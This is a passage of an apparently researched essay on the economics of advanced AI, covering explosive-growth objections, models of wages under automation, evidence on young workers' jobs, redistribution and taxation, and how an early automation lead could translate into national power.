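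Some people would prefer slower growth even if nothing stood in its way. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that beyond a certain point more income adds little to well-being, while production continues to use up energy and materials. Greater efficiency does not solve this, they say, because people respond to it by consuming more. They would cap resource use and favour AI tools over autonomous agents. Ordinary economics also offers an argument for caution. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2024 result by Charles Jones that even explosive growth cannot make up for a small risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The result rests on the standard assumption that extra income matters less the richer people are.

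A voter could accept all six premises and still choose to go slowly, so the supposition does not answer this objection. Going slowly would be difficult while rivals press ahead, and would require agreements between states.

### Whether small obstacles add up

Clancy does not think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as scarce materials in one industry, licences in another and slow experiments in a third. Some of the extra thinking would also be wasted, as when rival advertisers or litigants use AI to cancel out each other's efforts.

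The bottleneck formula supports him. Suppose people must still do 5% of tasks because of laws, another 10% because customers prefer people, and another 15% because there aren't enough robots. With an elasticity of 0.5 and displaced workers left idle, output could rise at least sixfold if only one of these obstacles existed. With all three, people would still do 30% of tasks and output could rise only 3.3-fold, or about 13% a year over ten years. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, output could rise elevenfold, or about 27% a year over the same period.

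The nine verdicts in the table combine in a similar way. If "unlikely" meant a 10% chance and "very unlikely" a 3% chance, and the objections were independent, the chance that none of them would block explosive growth would be only 52%. That is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds, although they do not calculate them this way. They also stress that the objections are not independent. If the elasticity of substitution were high, several would fail together, and very capable AI might get around many obstacles at once.

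They also take seriously the possibility of an unforeseen bottleneck. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since early farming, and in that time one major new bottleneck appeared, the supply of people. From this record, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They lower this figure because the inputs they can identify still have room to expand; for example, only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up.

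Hammond criticises the growth models. He expects AI to speed up science dramatically but still finds it hard to imagine 30% growth lasting long. He thinks the returns to research will fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, and that gains from scale in one industry need not carry over to the whole economy. For example, a pizzeria that becomes more efficient as it expands eventually runs out of people who want pizza, and what it has learned may not help a restaurant that makes hamburgers.

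If Hammond is right about research, growth would not keep accelerating, but it could still be very fast for a time, because the simplest models produce fast growth without new technology. Hammond also argues that institutions and technology explain why some countries are rich, and he cites migrants to the United States, who immediately close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans. But AI workers in a rich country would have the same advantage. His doubt about whether courts, property rights and planning systems could survive such rapid change is harder to answer, because no country has ever experienced it.

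### Productivity, investment and adoption in 2026

American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, though nowhere near explosively. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, with output growing at 3.7% and hours worked hardly changing, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are unreliable, and statisticians have just revised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. Over the whole year, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

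Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Over nearly seven years, the difference adds up to about 5% more output per hour. Little of this is clearly due to AI. The period began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and in the latest year, when AI was most capable, productivity grew slightly more slowly than its average since 2019.

Spending on data centres makes GDP figures harder to interpret. GDP includes a new data centre in the year it is built, whether or not its AI proves useful, but excludes the value of imported chips. If a country raised this spending from 1% to 2% of GDP in one year and imported half of what it bought, growth that year would be about half a percentage point higher. If spending then stayed at 2%, the extra growth would disappear, because only an increase in spending adds to growth. A construction boom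 is therefore better evidence of what investors expect from AI than of its current effects.

Counting the firms that use AI does not show how much each one uses it. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one where AI agents keep the accounts. Managers may also not know how much their staff use AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes "secret cyborgs", employees who are much more productive with AI and hide this from their managers. If they keep the time they save for themselves, total output does not rise.

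Even where AI is used heavily, results can grow less than the amount of work it does. At Anthropic, the amount of code grew far more than the speed at which the models improved, and the same could happen with ordinary software. If writing code made up half the cost of a product and became free, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between code and the other inputs would allow at most twice as many finished products, however much code AI wrote.

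Statistics might be missing some of AI's benefit, since many people use it without paying. Past experience with free online content suggests that the omission is small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting such content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

### Why slow growth now settles little

Both sides of the debate expect growth to be slow at this stage. If AI had taken over 10% of all tasks in the past ten years and did them in unlimited quantity, the gain would be 11% with an elasticity of 0.5, or about 1% a year. AI has done far less than that. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, based on past automation, an economy heading for explosive growth and one heading for stagnation look the same for the next 75 years. Charles Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority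 of weak links.

Suppose someone puts the probability of explosive growth in the 2030s at 50%, and thinks ordinary growth in 2026 would be 85% likely if explosive growth is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Observing ordinary growth in 2026 should then lower their estimate only to 47%. Similarly, a quarter with 3.6% productivity growth is weak evidence for explosive growth, because such a quarter is also quite likely in a world where AI never does more than assist workers.

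Present data count against the claim that tasks can easily replace one another. If they could, a few very cheap tasks would already have raised output a great deal, as the table of limits shows for an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. The falling share of income that goes to computers also suggests that the elasticity is low. A rise in the share of tasks that AI completes without human help, or in computers' share of income, would be a more informative early sign of change than GDP.

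### What economists forecast

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the figures he chose and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, the total gain would be under 1% by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% by theirs. O'Neill and colleagues explain that low forecasts generally assume AI about as capable as recent models, such as GPT-4 from 2023, while high ones assume AGI.

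Surveys have often blurred the same distinction. Clancy and Besiroglu cite one in which 20% of economists thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61% were uncertain. An economist who expected little progress in AI could have given the same answer as one who expected AGI to make little difference. A question about growth under rapid AI progress is much more useful if it states which tasks AI can do and whether robots are included.

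Even economists who take AGI seriously tend to forecast far less than 30% growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than that case assumes. The case extends the historical pace of the computer industry to everything else. If AI could replace people in all cognitive work within a few years, that pace would be too slow for offices and laboratories. The forecast would then depend mostly on how soon robots could do the remaining work.

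## Jobs, wages and income

Work that machines cannot yet do slows growth, but it also keeps people's pay high. AI that could do all human cognitive work would remove that protection from office workers, and capable robots would remove it from most other workers. People debating what would happen next often confuse four questions: whether jobs exist, what they pay, what share of national income goes to workers, and whether people without wages are poor.

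AI could affect jobs, wages and income differently. Everyone might have a job that pays a dollar an hour, while a retired person with a good pension earns no wage and is not poor. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek says that about two-thirds of national income is paid for work. He thinks this labour share is almost certain to fall, but that wages could rise or fall. If output per person rose twentyfold while the labour share fell to one-sixth, average pay would still be five times what it is today.

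### Why wages could rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines take them over in order of how much computation each one needs. In a task that machines can do, one unit of capital does the same work as one worker. Only people can do the other tasks, and the economy needs all of them. Suppose there are K machines per worker, machines can do a share a of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Output per worker, Y, and the wage, w, are then:

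Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

w = Y² × (1 − a)²

The table assumes ten machines per worker and measures output and wages in units of what one person could produce without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

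At first, automation raises pay because people can concentrate on the tasks that still need them, and those tasks limit total output. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, pay starts to fall because too many people compete for the tasks that remain. Just above 90%, there is no longer enough work that only people can do, so some of them return to tasks that machines also do. The formulas then stop applying, and a worker earns exactly what a machine earns.

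Having more machines per worker postpones the fall in wages. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many there are.

They simulate four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Which tasks machines take over | What happens to wages |
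|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Bout of automation | A large share within a few years, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |

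The starting values imply that in a collapse the wage falls to about 36% of its original level. In the baseline AGI scenario, output still goes on to grow by 18% a year. Wages can collapse even if some work always remains for people, as in the bout of automation, because machines take over tasks faster than savers can pay for new machines.

Wages can recover after falling if AI also speeds up research, because better technology raises the return on machines and therefore wages, even as the labour share keeps shrinking. Scarce natural resources have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh assume that 10% of income goes to the owners of a resource in fixed supply, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. They do not combine the two effects in one model, so their work does not show which would be larger.

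### If a machine does the work for a dollar

Suppose a machine can do an hour of an accountant's work for $1. An employer who can rent as many of these machines as she likes will not pay a person more than $1 for the same work. The wage can stay higher only if the machines are hard to get or if the person offers something they don't.

Machines will be hard to get at first. If chips are scarce, an hour of machine time might rent for $40 even though it costs $1 to provide, and the accountant can charge nearly $40 until manufacturers meet demand. She might also do something the machine cannot, such as taking legal responsibility for the accounts. In Korinek's example, a person must approve everything a machine produces. That approval would be extremely valuable because the output is worthless without it, but the pay would fall if millions of people were qualified to give it.

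Customers may also insist that a person do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Shulman doubts that many jobs would survive this way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he discusses nannies, whose work people often call safe from automation. A robot nanny could work around the clock and draw on experience with millions of children. A parent who earns about as much as a human nanny has to work about an hour to pay for an hour of the nanny's time, and Shulman thinks few parents would pay that for worse care.

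Training workers does not keep their wage above $1 an hour if the machine has the same skills. Korinek imagines an AI that can fully replace radiologists, whose nearly 20 years of education would become worthless. Many would move into general practice and push down pay there too. A minimum wage of $15 would protect the pay of anyone who kept a job, but an employer could still use the machine instead. Higher demand for accounting would not help either, because firms would meet it with more machines at $1 an hour.

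Comparative advantage is the principle that two countries both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. It explains why there could still be work for people if AI outperforms them, but it doesn't determine their pay. A busy lawyer hires a typist because her own hours are limited. Firms can keep building machines, so machine time isn't limited in the same way.

A dollar might buy much more than it does now, though. If automation cut prices to a tenth, a wage of $1 would buy what $10 buys today. Rent might not fall, because the amount of land in a city centre is fixed.

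### Whether some work stays scarce

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any work given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, from supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and design. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, because any of it left only to people would hold back the economy and become expensive enough to be worth automating. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, but only where their wages are lower than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Wages would therefore not rise steadily even in jobs that are never automated.

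The labour share then falls towards zero. It can be no higher than the compute needed to replace all human workers, divided by the sum of that compute and all machine compute. AI data centres could have run 18 million brain-equivalents in late 2025. If one brain-equivalent can replace each person, nine doublings would produce about as many brain-equivalents as there are people, and another seven would push the maximum labour share below 1%.

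Restrepo nevertheless argues that wages as a whole would be at least as high as before AGI, because any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. This argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

Korinek and Suh can find that wages collapse where Restrepo finds that they rise because of the price of equipment. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that the yearly return on capital, before subtracting wear, roughly triples from about 16% to 50%. People who kept to the old methods would therefore pay about three times as much to use their machines and have much less left for wages. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when other inputs are scarce, but expects AGI to increase the supply of land and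 energy too. Even if wages fell, he adds, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would rise. Workers who owned no land could still be worse off.

Restrepo also describes two ways the transition could go. If computing power limits automation, firms replace people gradually, and total wages keep rising. If chips are plentiful and software is the limit, a worker's pay can drop overnight when a program can do the last task that only people with her skills could do. Workers whose tasks are hard to automate would meanwhile earn large temporary wage premiums.

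### Young workers in exposed jobs

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. Job losses on that scale do not appear in employment data up to mid-2026, but hiring of young people has weakened in the occupations where AI is most useful.

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment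 in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%.

The 19% overstates the number of jobs lost. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a warehouse lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so the same person counts twice in the gap between them. But other details suggest that AI is a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. Firms have hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. Base pay has hardly changed, so wages may give little early warning of falling demand for workers.

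*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, collects the evidence on the other side. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Only 5% of American firms report that AI has affected their employment, and gains are as common as losses. A large Danish study found that AI changed what workers did but not their employment, hours or earnings. In another study, firms that adopted AI employed 10% more people two years later, though firms that were already growing may have been quicker to adopt it.

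These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different people. A fall in hiring of 23-year-olds barely changes total employment in an occupation. It can also be missing from unemployment figures by occupation, because surveys classify unemployed people by their last job and a new graduate may never have had one. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

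The dispute about causes is harder to settle. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and SIEPR cites researchers, including Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between the two events. Other possible causes are overhiring during the pandemic and remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, which could mean either that something other than AI is hurting graduates or that AI affects them because they do the work it is good at.

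With controls for other causes, the decline in entry-level jobs is notable only from 2024. A decline that starts in 2024 is more consistent with an effect of AI than one that starts in 2022, because the models of 2022 could do very little office work. AI probably accounts for part of the decline since 2024 and little of any earlier decline.

### Redistribution from a much larger economy

Shulman is not worried about people losing their wages. Governments already redistribute a large part of output, and total government spending reaches half of GDP in some countries. He argues that if the economy grew a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, people would be far richer than they are now, even without working.

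World output is now about $14,000 per person a year, so 1% of an economy 100 times larger, divided equally, would give everyone on Earth today's average income. Some things, such as houses by the sea, would stay scarce, but food, medicine and most manufactured goods would not.

The money would have to cross borders, however. Rich countries now give roughly 0.3% of their income in aid. If their income grew a hundredfold, the same share would come to almost $3,000 a year for each person in the rest of the world. That would transform the poorest countries but still leave them far behind the rich ones. Shulman thinks a more even split is possible because governments could allocate rights to release heat according to population, though no treaty does this now.

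The harder period comes before the economy has grown much. If output has only doubled when wages fall to 36% of their old level, as in Korinek and Suh's collapse, workers who once received $66 of every $100 produced would receive $24 of every $200. Making up their loss would take $42, or 21% of output, on top of existing government spending. Korinek also warns of a recession if people who lose their jobs cut their spending before the gains from AI arrive. O'Neill and colleagues favour a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, partly to keep up demand for what AI produces.

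A government could instead slow automation to keep workers scarce. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace of automation that makes wages grow fastest in their baseline AGI scenario. The government starts to limit automation after 14 years, and wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced. A few years' delay might be worthwhile while the government sets up payments, but a permanent slowdown would leave workers far worse off than redistribution would.

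### What a state could tax when wages shrink

Governments now raise most of their revenue from people who work. In the United States, personal income tax and payroll taxes supply more than three-quarters of federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. With a labour share of two-thirds, it collects 25% of output. If the labour share fell to 10%, it would collect only 16.5%, while many more people would need support. To collect 25% again, it would have to tax capital income at about 24%.

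That rate is not unusual, but taxing capital reduces future output more in a fast-growing economy. In the earlier example, half of output goes into new machines, each machine earns back its price in a year, and growth is 40%. If the state takes a quarter of output for people to spend and owners invest half of the rest, growth drops to 27.5%. After ten years the economy is 11 times its original size instead of 29 times. Governments competing with rivals might not accept slower growth, and owners could move their data centres to countries with lower taxes.

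Land and natural resources cannot move, and taxing them does not reduce their supply. Shulman proposes that states auction them at market rates, which he thinks would discourage almost no activity. But he is describing a mature economy whose growth has run into natural limits. Today these resources earn less than 5% of income, so even a tax that took all of that income would raise less than a quarter of the 21% needed in the example above.

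A public investment fund could fill part of the gap. If it owned a fifth of all capital and capital received 90% of income, it would earn 18% of output, though it would have to reinvest some of that to keep its stake. Restrepo similarly suggests treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns. A fund has to buy before investors bid up the price of AI companies, and a later government could sell the fund's holdings or spend the money.

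Cash dividends pay out revenue but do not raise it. Alaska uses part of its oil wealth to pay residents an equal sum each year, while Norway puts its oil revenue in a fund and spends some of the returns through the state budget. The political advantage of a dividend is that every voter notices a cut. The different timing of these revenue sources suggests that states should build up a fund early, rely on capital taxes during the boom, and shift to charges for land and resources as those become scarce.

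### When a state no longer needs its people

Shulman expects democracies to redistribute more than they do now. He thinks that if a typical person could earn $500,000 a year by working or receive $100 million from natural resources, voters would easily choose the second. Wiblin asks why people would keep their political power once the state no longer needed them to work, pay taxes or fight.

States have needed their people for economic growth, labour and military power, which gave people some bargaining power even before they could vote. A general strike in 1893 helped Belgian men win the vote. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, while it was fighting a war with mass conscription. Other pressures contributed in both countries, but neither government could easily do without the people making the demand. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today,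 the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI they "would not be missed".

A ruler who drew revenue from data centres and relied on automated police and armies would lose little from a strike or a tax revolt. Shulman warns that dictators could then impoverish, torture or kill their citizens without the practical consequences that restrain them now.

Oil lets a state raise money without much help from its people, so it gives some idea of what to expect. Norway and Alaska share the proceeds widely, while elsewhere a small elite steals much of the money. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions need to be in place before the money arrives. Wiblin notes that keeping everyone comfortable might take only 1% of output, so even mildly benevolent rulers might provide it. They might also respect the law for their own protection. Shulman adds that emigration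 would protect people if other countries took them in, and that a cruel regime would lose little by letting them go.

None of these safeguards gives citizens the leverage they have while the state still depends on them as workers and soldiers. Citizens are in a much better position to secure voting rights and a legal claim to public wealth before machines can replace them in those roles.

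## From a larger economy to national power

Shulman's fifth premise is that the first state to automate its economy gains power out of proportion to its lead. National power here means the resources a state can use for its own purposes, such as research, foreign aid or an army. The size of the economy limits those resources but does not determine them, because states differ in how much output they have left after meeting their own costs.

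### Gross and net resources

Most comparisons of power start from GDP or population. The political scientist Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that these gross figures mislead, and that one should subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* describes the remainder, called net resources, as what a nation has left after paying its internal costs. InDepthNews' *The Secret of Greatness Lies in Net Resources* gives the example of the war between China and Japan that began in 1937. China had far more people and a large army, but Japan spent less on production, welfare and security, so it had more to fight with.

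Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head to get a rough measure of a country's net resources. At market exchange rates, American GDP in 2024 was about 1.6 times China's, and GDP per head was about 6.5 times China's, so by this measure the United States had about ten times China's net resources. If GDP is adjusted for China's lower prices, China has the larger economy, and American net resources are about 2.4 times China's.

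This formula would become unreliable if AI could fully substitute for human cognitive work. It treats a large population as a cost, since people need food, housing and schools. Machine workers need chips, electricity and repairs, and these costs would not show up in GDP per head. A small country full of data centres would therefore look very powerful even if it spent most of its output on replacing worn-out chips. In a large automated economy, the cost of supporting people could also become trivial. A country that spends a fifth of its output on this today would need only 0.2% after growing a hundredfold if total spending on people stayed the same, although voters would probably demand an increase.

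Using output for national power also slows growth, because a robot that the state takes for its own use cannot help to build more robots. In the earlier example of an economy growing by 40% a year, growth fell to 27.5% when the state took a quarter of output. A government that reinvested everything it could would have a larger economy later but fewer resources to use now.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in size

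Suppose two economies of equal size automate at different times. The leader grows at the new rate while the follower hardly grows, and once the follower has automated too, both grow equally fast. If the leader automates L years earlier and then doubles in size every D years, it ends up 2^(L/D) times as large as the follower.

| Growth after automation | Leader's relative size, one-year lead | Three-month lead |
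|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 30% a year | 1.3 | 1.07 |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 1.2 |
| Doubling every six months | 4 | 1.4 |
| Doubling every two months | 64 | 2.8 |
| Doubling every month | 4,096 | 8 |

The same one-year lead can therefore be negligible or overwhelming, depending almost entirely on the doubling time. At Binder's central estimate of four to eight months, the leader would be between 2.8 and 8 times as large as the follower. In his slowest case, 36 months, it would be only 26% larger. According to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, a country that delays could face rivals with 10, 100 and then 1,000 times its output. A thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, which means a delay of ten years if the rivals' output doubles every year, but only ten months if it doubles every month.

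A follower can offset a small gap in economic size by spending a larger share of its output. It can match a leader twice its size that spends 5% of output on some purpose by spending 10% of its own. But it would have to spend its entire output to match 1.6% of the output of a leader 64 times its size.

The largest ratios in the table would exceed physical limits if energy use grew in step with output. Twelve doublings would raise energy use 4,096-fold, but the heat limit for the whole Earth is only about seven doublings above present use. A country that now uses a fifth of the world's energy could double its use about nine times before it reached that limit on its own. A bigger lead would require much more output per unit of energy, or industry in space.

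Such a lead is also temporary. When the leader reaches natural limits and slows down, a follower one year behind reaches the same point a year later. The leader has a first-mover advantage, meaning a gain that later arrivals cannot undo, only if it grows at an ever faster rate or takes resources that the follower needs.

### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines both routes and leaves military intervention aside. For growth that speeds up, it uses this formula:

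Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, with k at 0.001, so that they first grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger is 1.5 times the size of the smaller at the start, 2.25 times after ten years, 6 times after 15 and 13.5 times after 16. Shortly afterwards the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it must fail before then.

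This calculation leaves out trade. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and could outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought considers this plausible for the United States because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A share of 25% cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%. The precedent is weak because Britain must have started with less than an eighth of the world economy, so it could expand by selling to a much larger world. The United States and its allies already produce more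 than half of world output.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes the same historical comparison and describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. The original divergence was slow. Coefficient Giving notes that income per head in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. A difference in growth of 0.7 percentage points a year produces that change. An economy that doubled every year would make the same fivefold gain on a stagnant one in 28 months.

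No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce ASML's work before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in 19 months, but one that grew by 30% a year would need more than four years, and few elected governments would survive such a slow recovery. Forethought thinks a government might accept the loss for lasting dominance, but would more likely withdraw from trade gradually.

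The members of a dominant bloc might also fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this fear would deter a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can stop its regions from breaking away.

A single company could in principle do the same. Forethought imagines one that owns $1 trillion of productive equipment and has nine months before rivals match its AI. It would have to double its stock every month to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of equipment. If the stock doubled once a year, which Forethought considers more realistic just after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, Forethought says such a takeover is more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first.

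### Copying and slow adoption

One objection that Forethought finds fairly convincing is that followers can copy. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. The mere announcement of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build. A competitor can also train its own model on the answers of a rented one, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

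Trade would spread the technology even if nobody stole it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. It thinks an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian states is the most likely to make that effort.

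A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI did all the research, because there would be no human researchers to bribe and no human spy could join the staff. This is a good argument about research methods, but it doesn't apply to products that a company has to sell to profit from them.

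Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. At the ratios in the table, a three-month lag would make a follower's economy about 16% smaller than the leader's if output doubled every year, and one-eighth the size of the leader's if output doubled every month. But a leader that feared losing its advantage could keep its best models private, and a follower would still need chips to run any models it obtained.

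A country can also be slow to use its own inventions. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, most benefit the country that adopts them most widely, which need not be the one that invented them. Germany led in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States trained far more ordinary engineers, spread new machine tools through its factories and became the leading economy. If one country develops AGI a year before its rival but takes three years to put it to work, while the rival takes one, the rival's fast growth begins a year earlier.

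Ding's argument fits the AI of 2026, which people still have to learn to use. It is weaker if AI can do all human cognitive work, because AI that can do an engineer's job removes the shortage of engineers. But laws, power supplies and the willingness to let machines make decisions would still differ between countries. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) doubts that the leaders in frontier models will necessarily gain most, because it considers each country's labour market, public finances and the effect of job losses on consumer demand equally important.

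Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior security officials and experts for OpenAI. In *AI and International Security*, they report that many of the interviewees considered AI adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

### Chips and reinvestment

Control of chips can preserve a lead even after the software has leaked, which is one purpose of American export controls. Reinvestment can also preserve it, since the richer economy can buy more chips each year. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a leader and a follower to find out when these effects outweigh copying.

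In his model, better technology leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the technology. Let β measure how strongly use improves technology, and ρ how strongly technology increases use. Left alone, the leader's advantages in technology and in use would fade at yearly rates a and b. If chips are plentiful, the gap widens when:

β × ρ > a × b

If both advantages fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, and feedbacks only slightly stronger than 0.2 are enough for the leader to pull away. This can happen even if AI does not improve itself. When chips are scarce, the leader can widen its lead by spending its extra income on more of them.

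Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income after 20 years, which from an equal start requires a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. In about five-eighths of the range he sampled for technology, an advantage grows by itself, as it might if AI improved AI faster than followers could copy. Runs in that part of the range produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only about 5% of the other runs ended in such a gap.

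Longer head starts made gaps larger but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. When investment adjusted quickly, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, especially if reinvestment is driving it. He assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, so his results don't measure how likely either is.

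### Claims on the oceans and space

A leader could also make its advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody uses yet, above all the solar energy that never reaches the Earth. Forethought argues that if a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the energy in the rest of the solar system, it would keep that share even after others had caught up in technology. Whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 60% of the energy is less clear, since other states would see the danger and might resist.

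The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any state to appropriate space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. But it leaves all states free to explore and use space, and it sets no limit on how much sunlight a state may collect. A 2015 US law lets citizens own what they extract from asteroids, and the US government maintains that extraction is not appropriation. A state could therefore use most of the accessible resources without claiming any territory. It could also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

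The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gives each coastal state the right to exploit resources and produce energy within 200 nautical miles of its shores. The American zone covers about 11 million square kilometres, more than ten times the area of China's undisputed zone. At the 37 watts per square metre assumed earlier, solar panels across the whole American zone would deliver about 20 times the world's present energy use.

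Beyond these zones lie the high seas, which cover nearly two-thirds of the ocean. No state may claim them, but any state may build installations there if it respects other states' use of the waters. Shulman's million watts per person would require panels covering about 40% of the Earth's surface, an area equal to nearly all of the high seas, so the first state to build on that scale would leave little room for others. The convention does, however, declare seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind and require miners to get permission from an international authority. The United States never joined the convention, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed. Neither treaty contains rules for dividing up resources that one state could exhaust within a few years.

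### The United States and China

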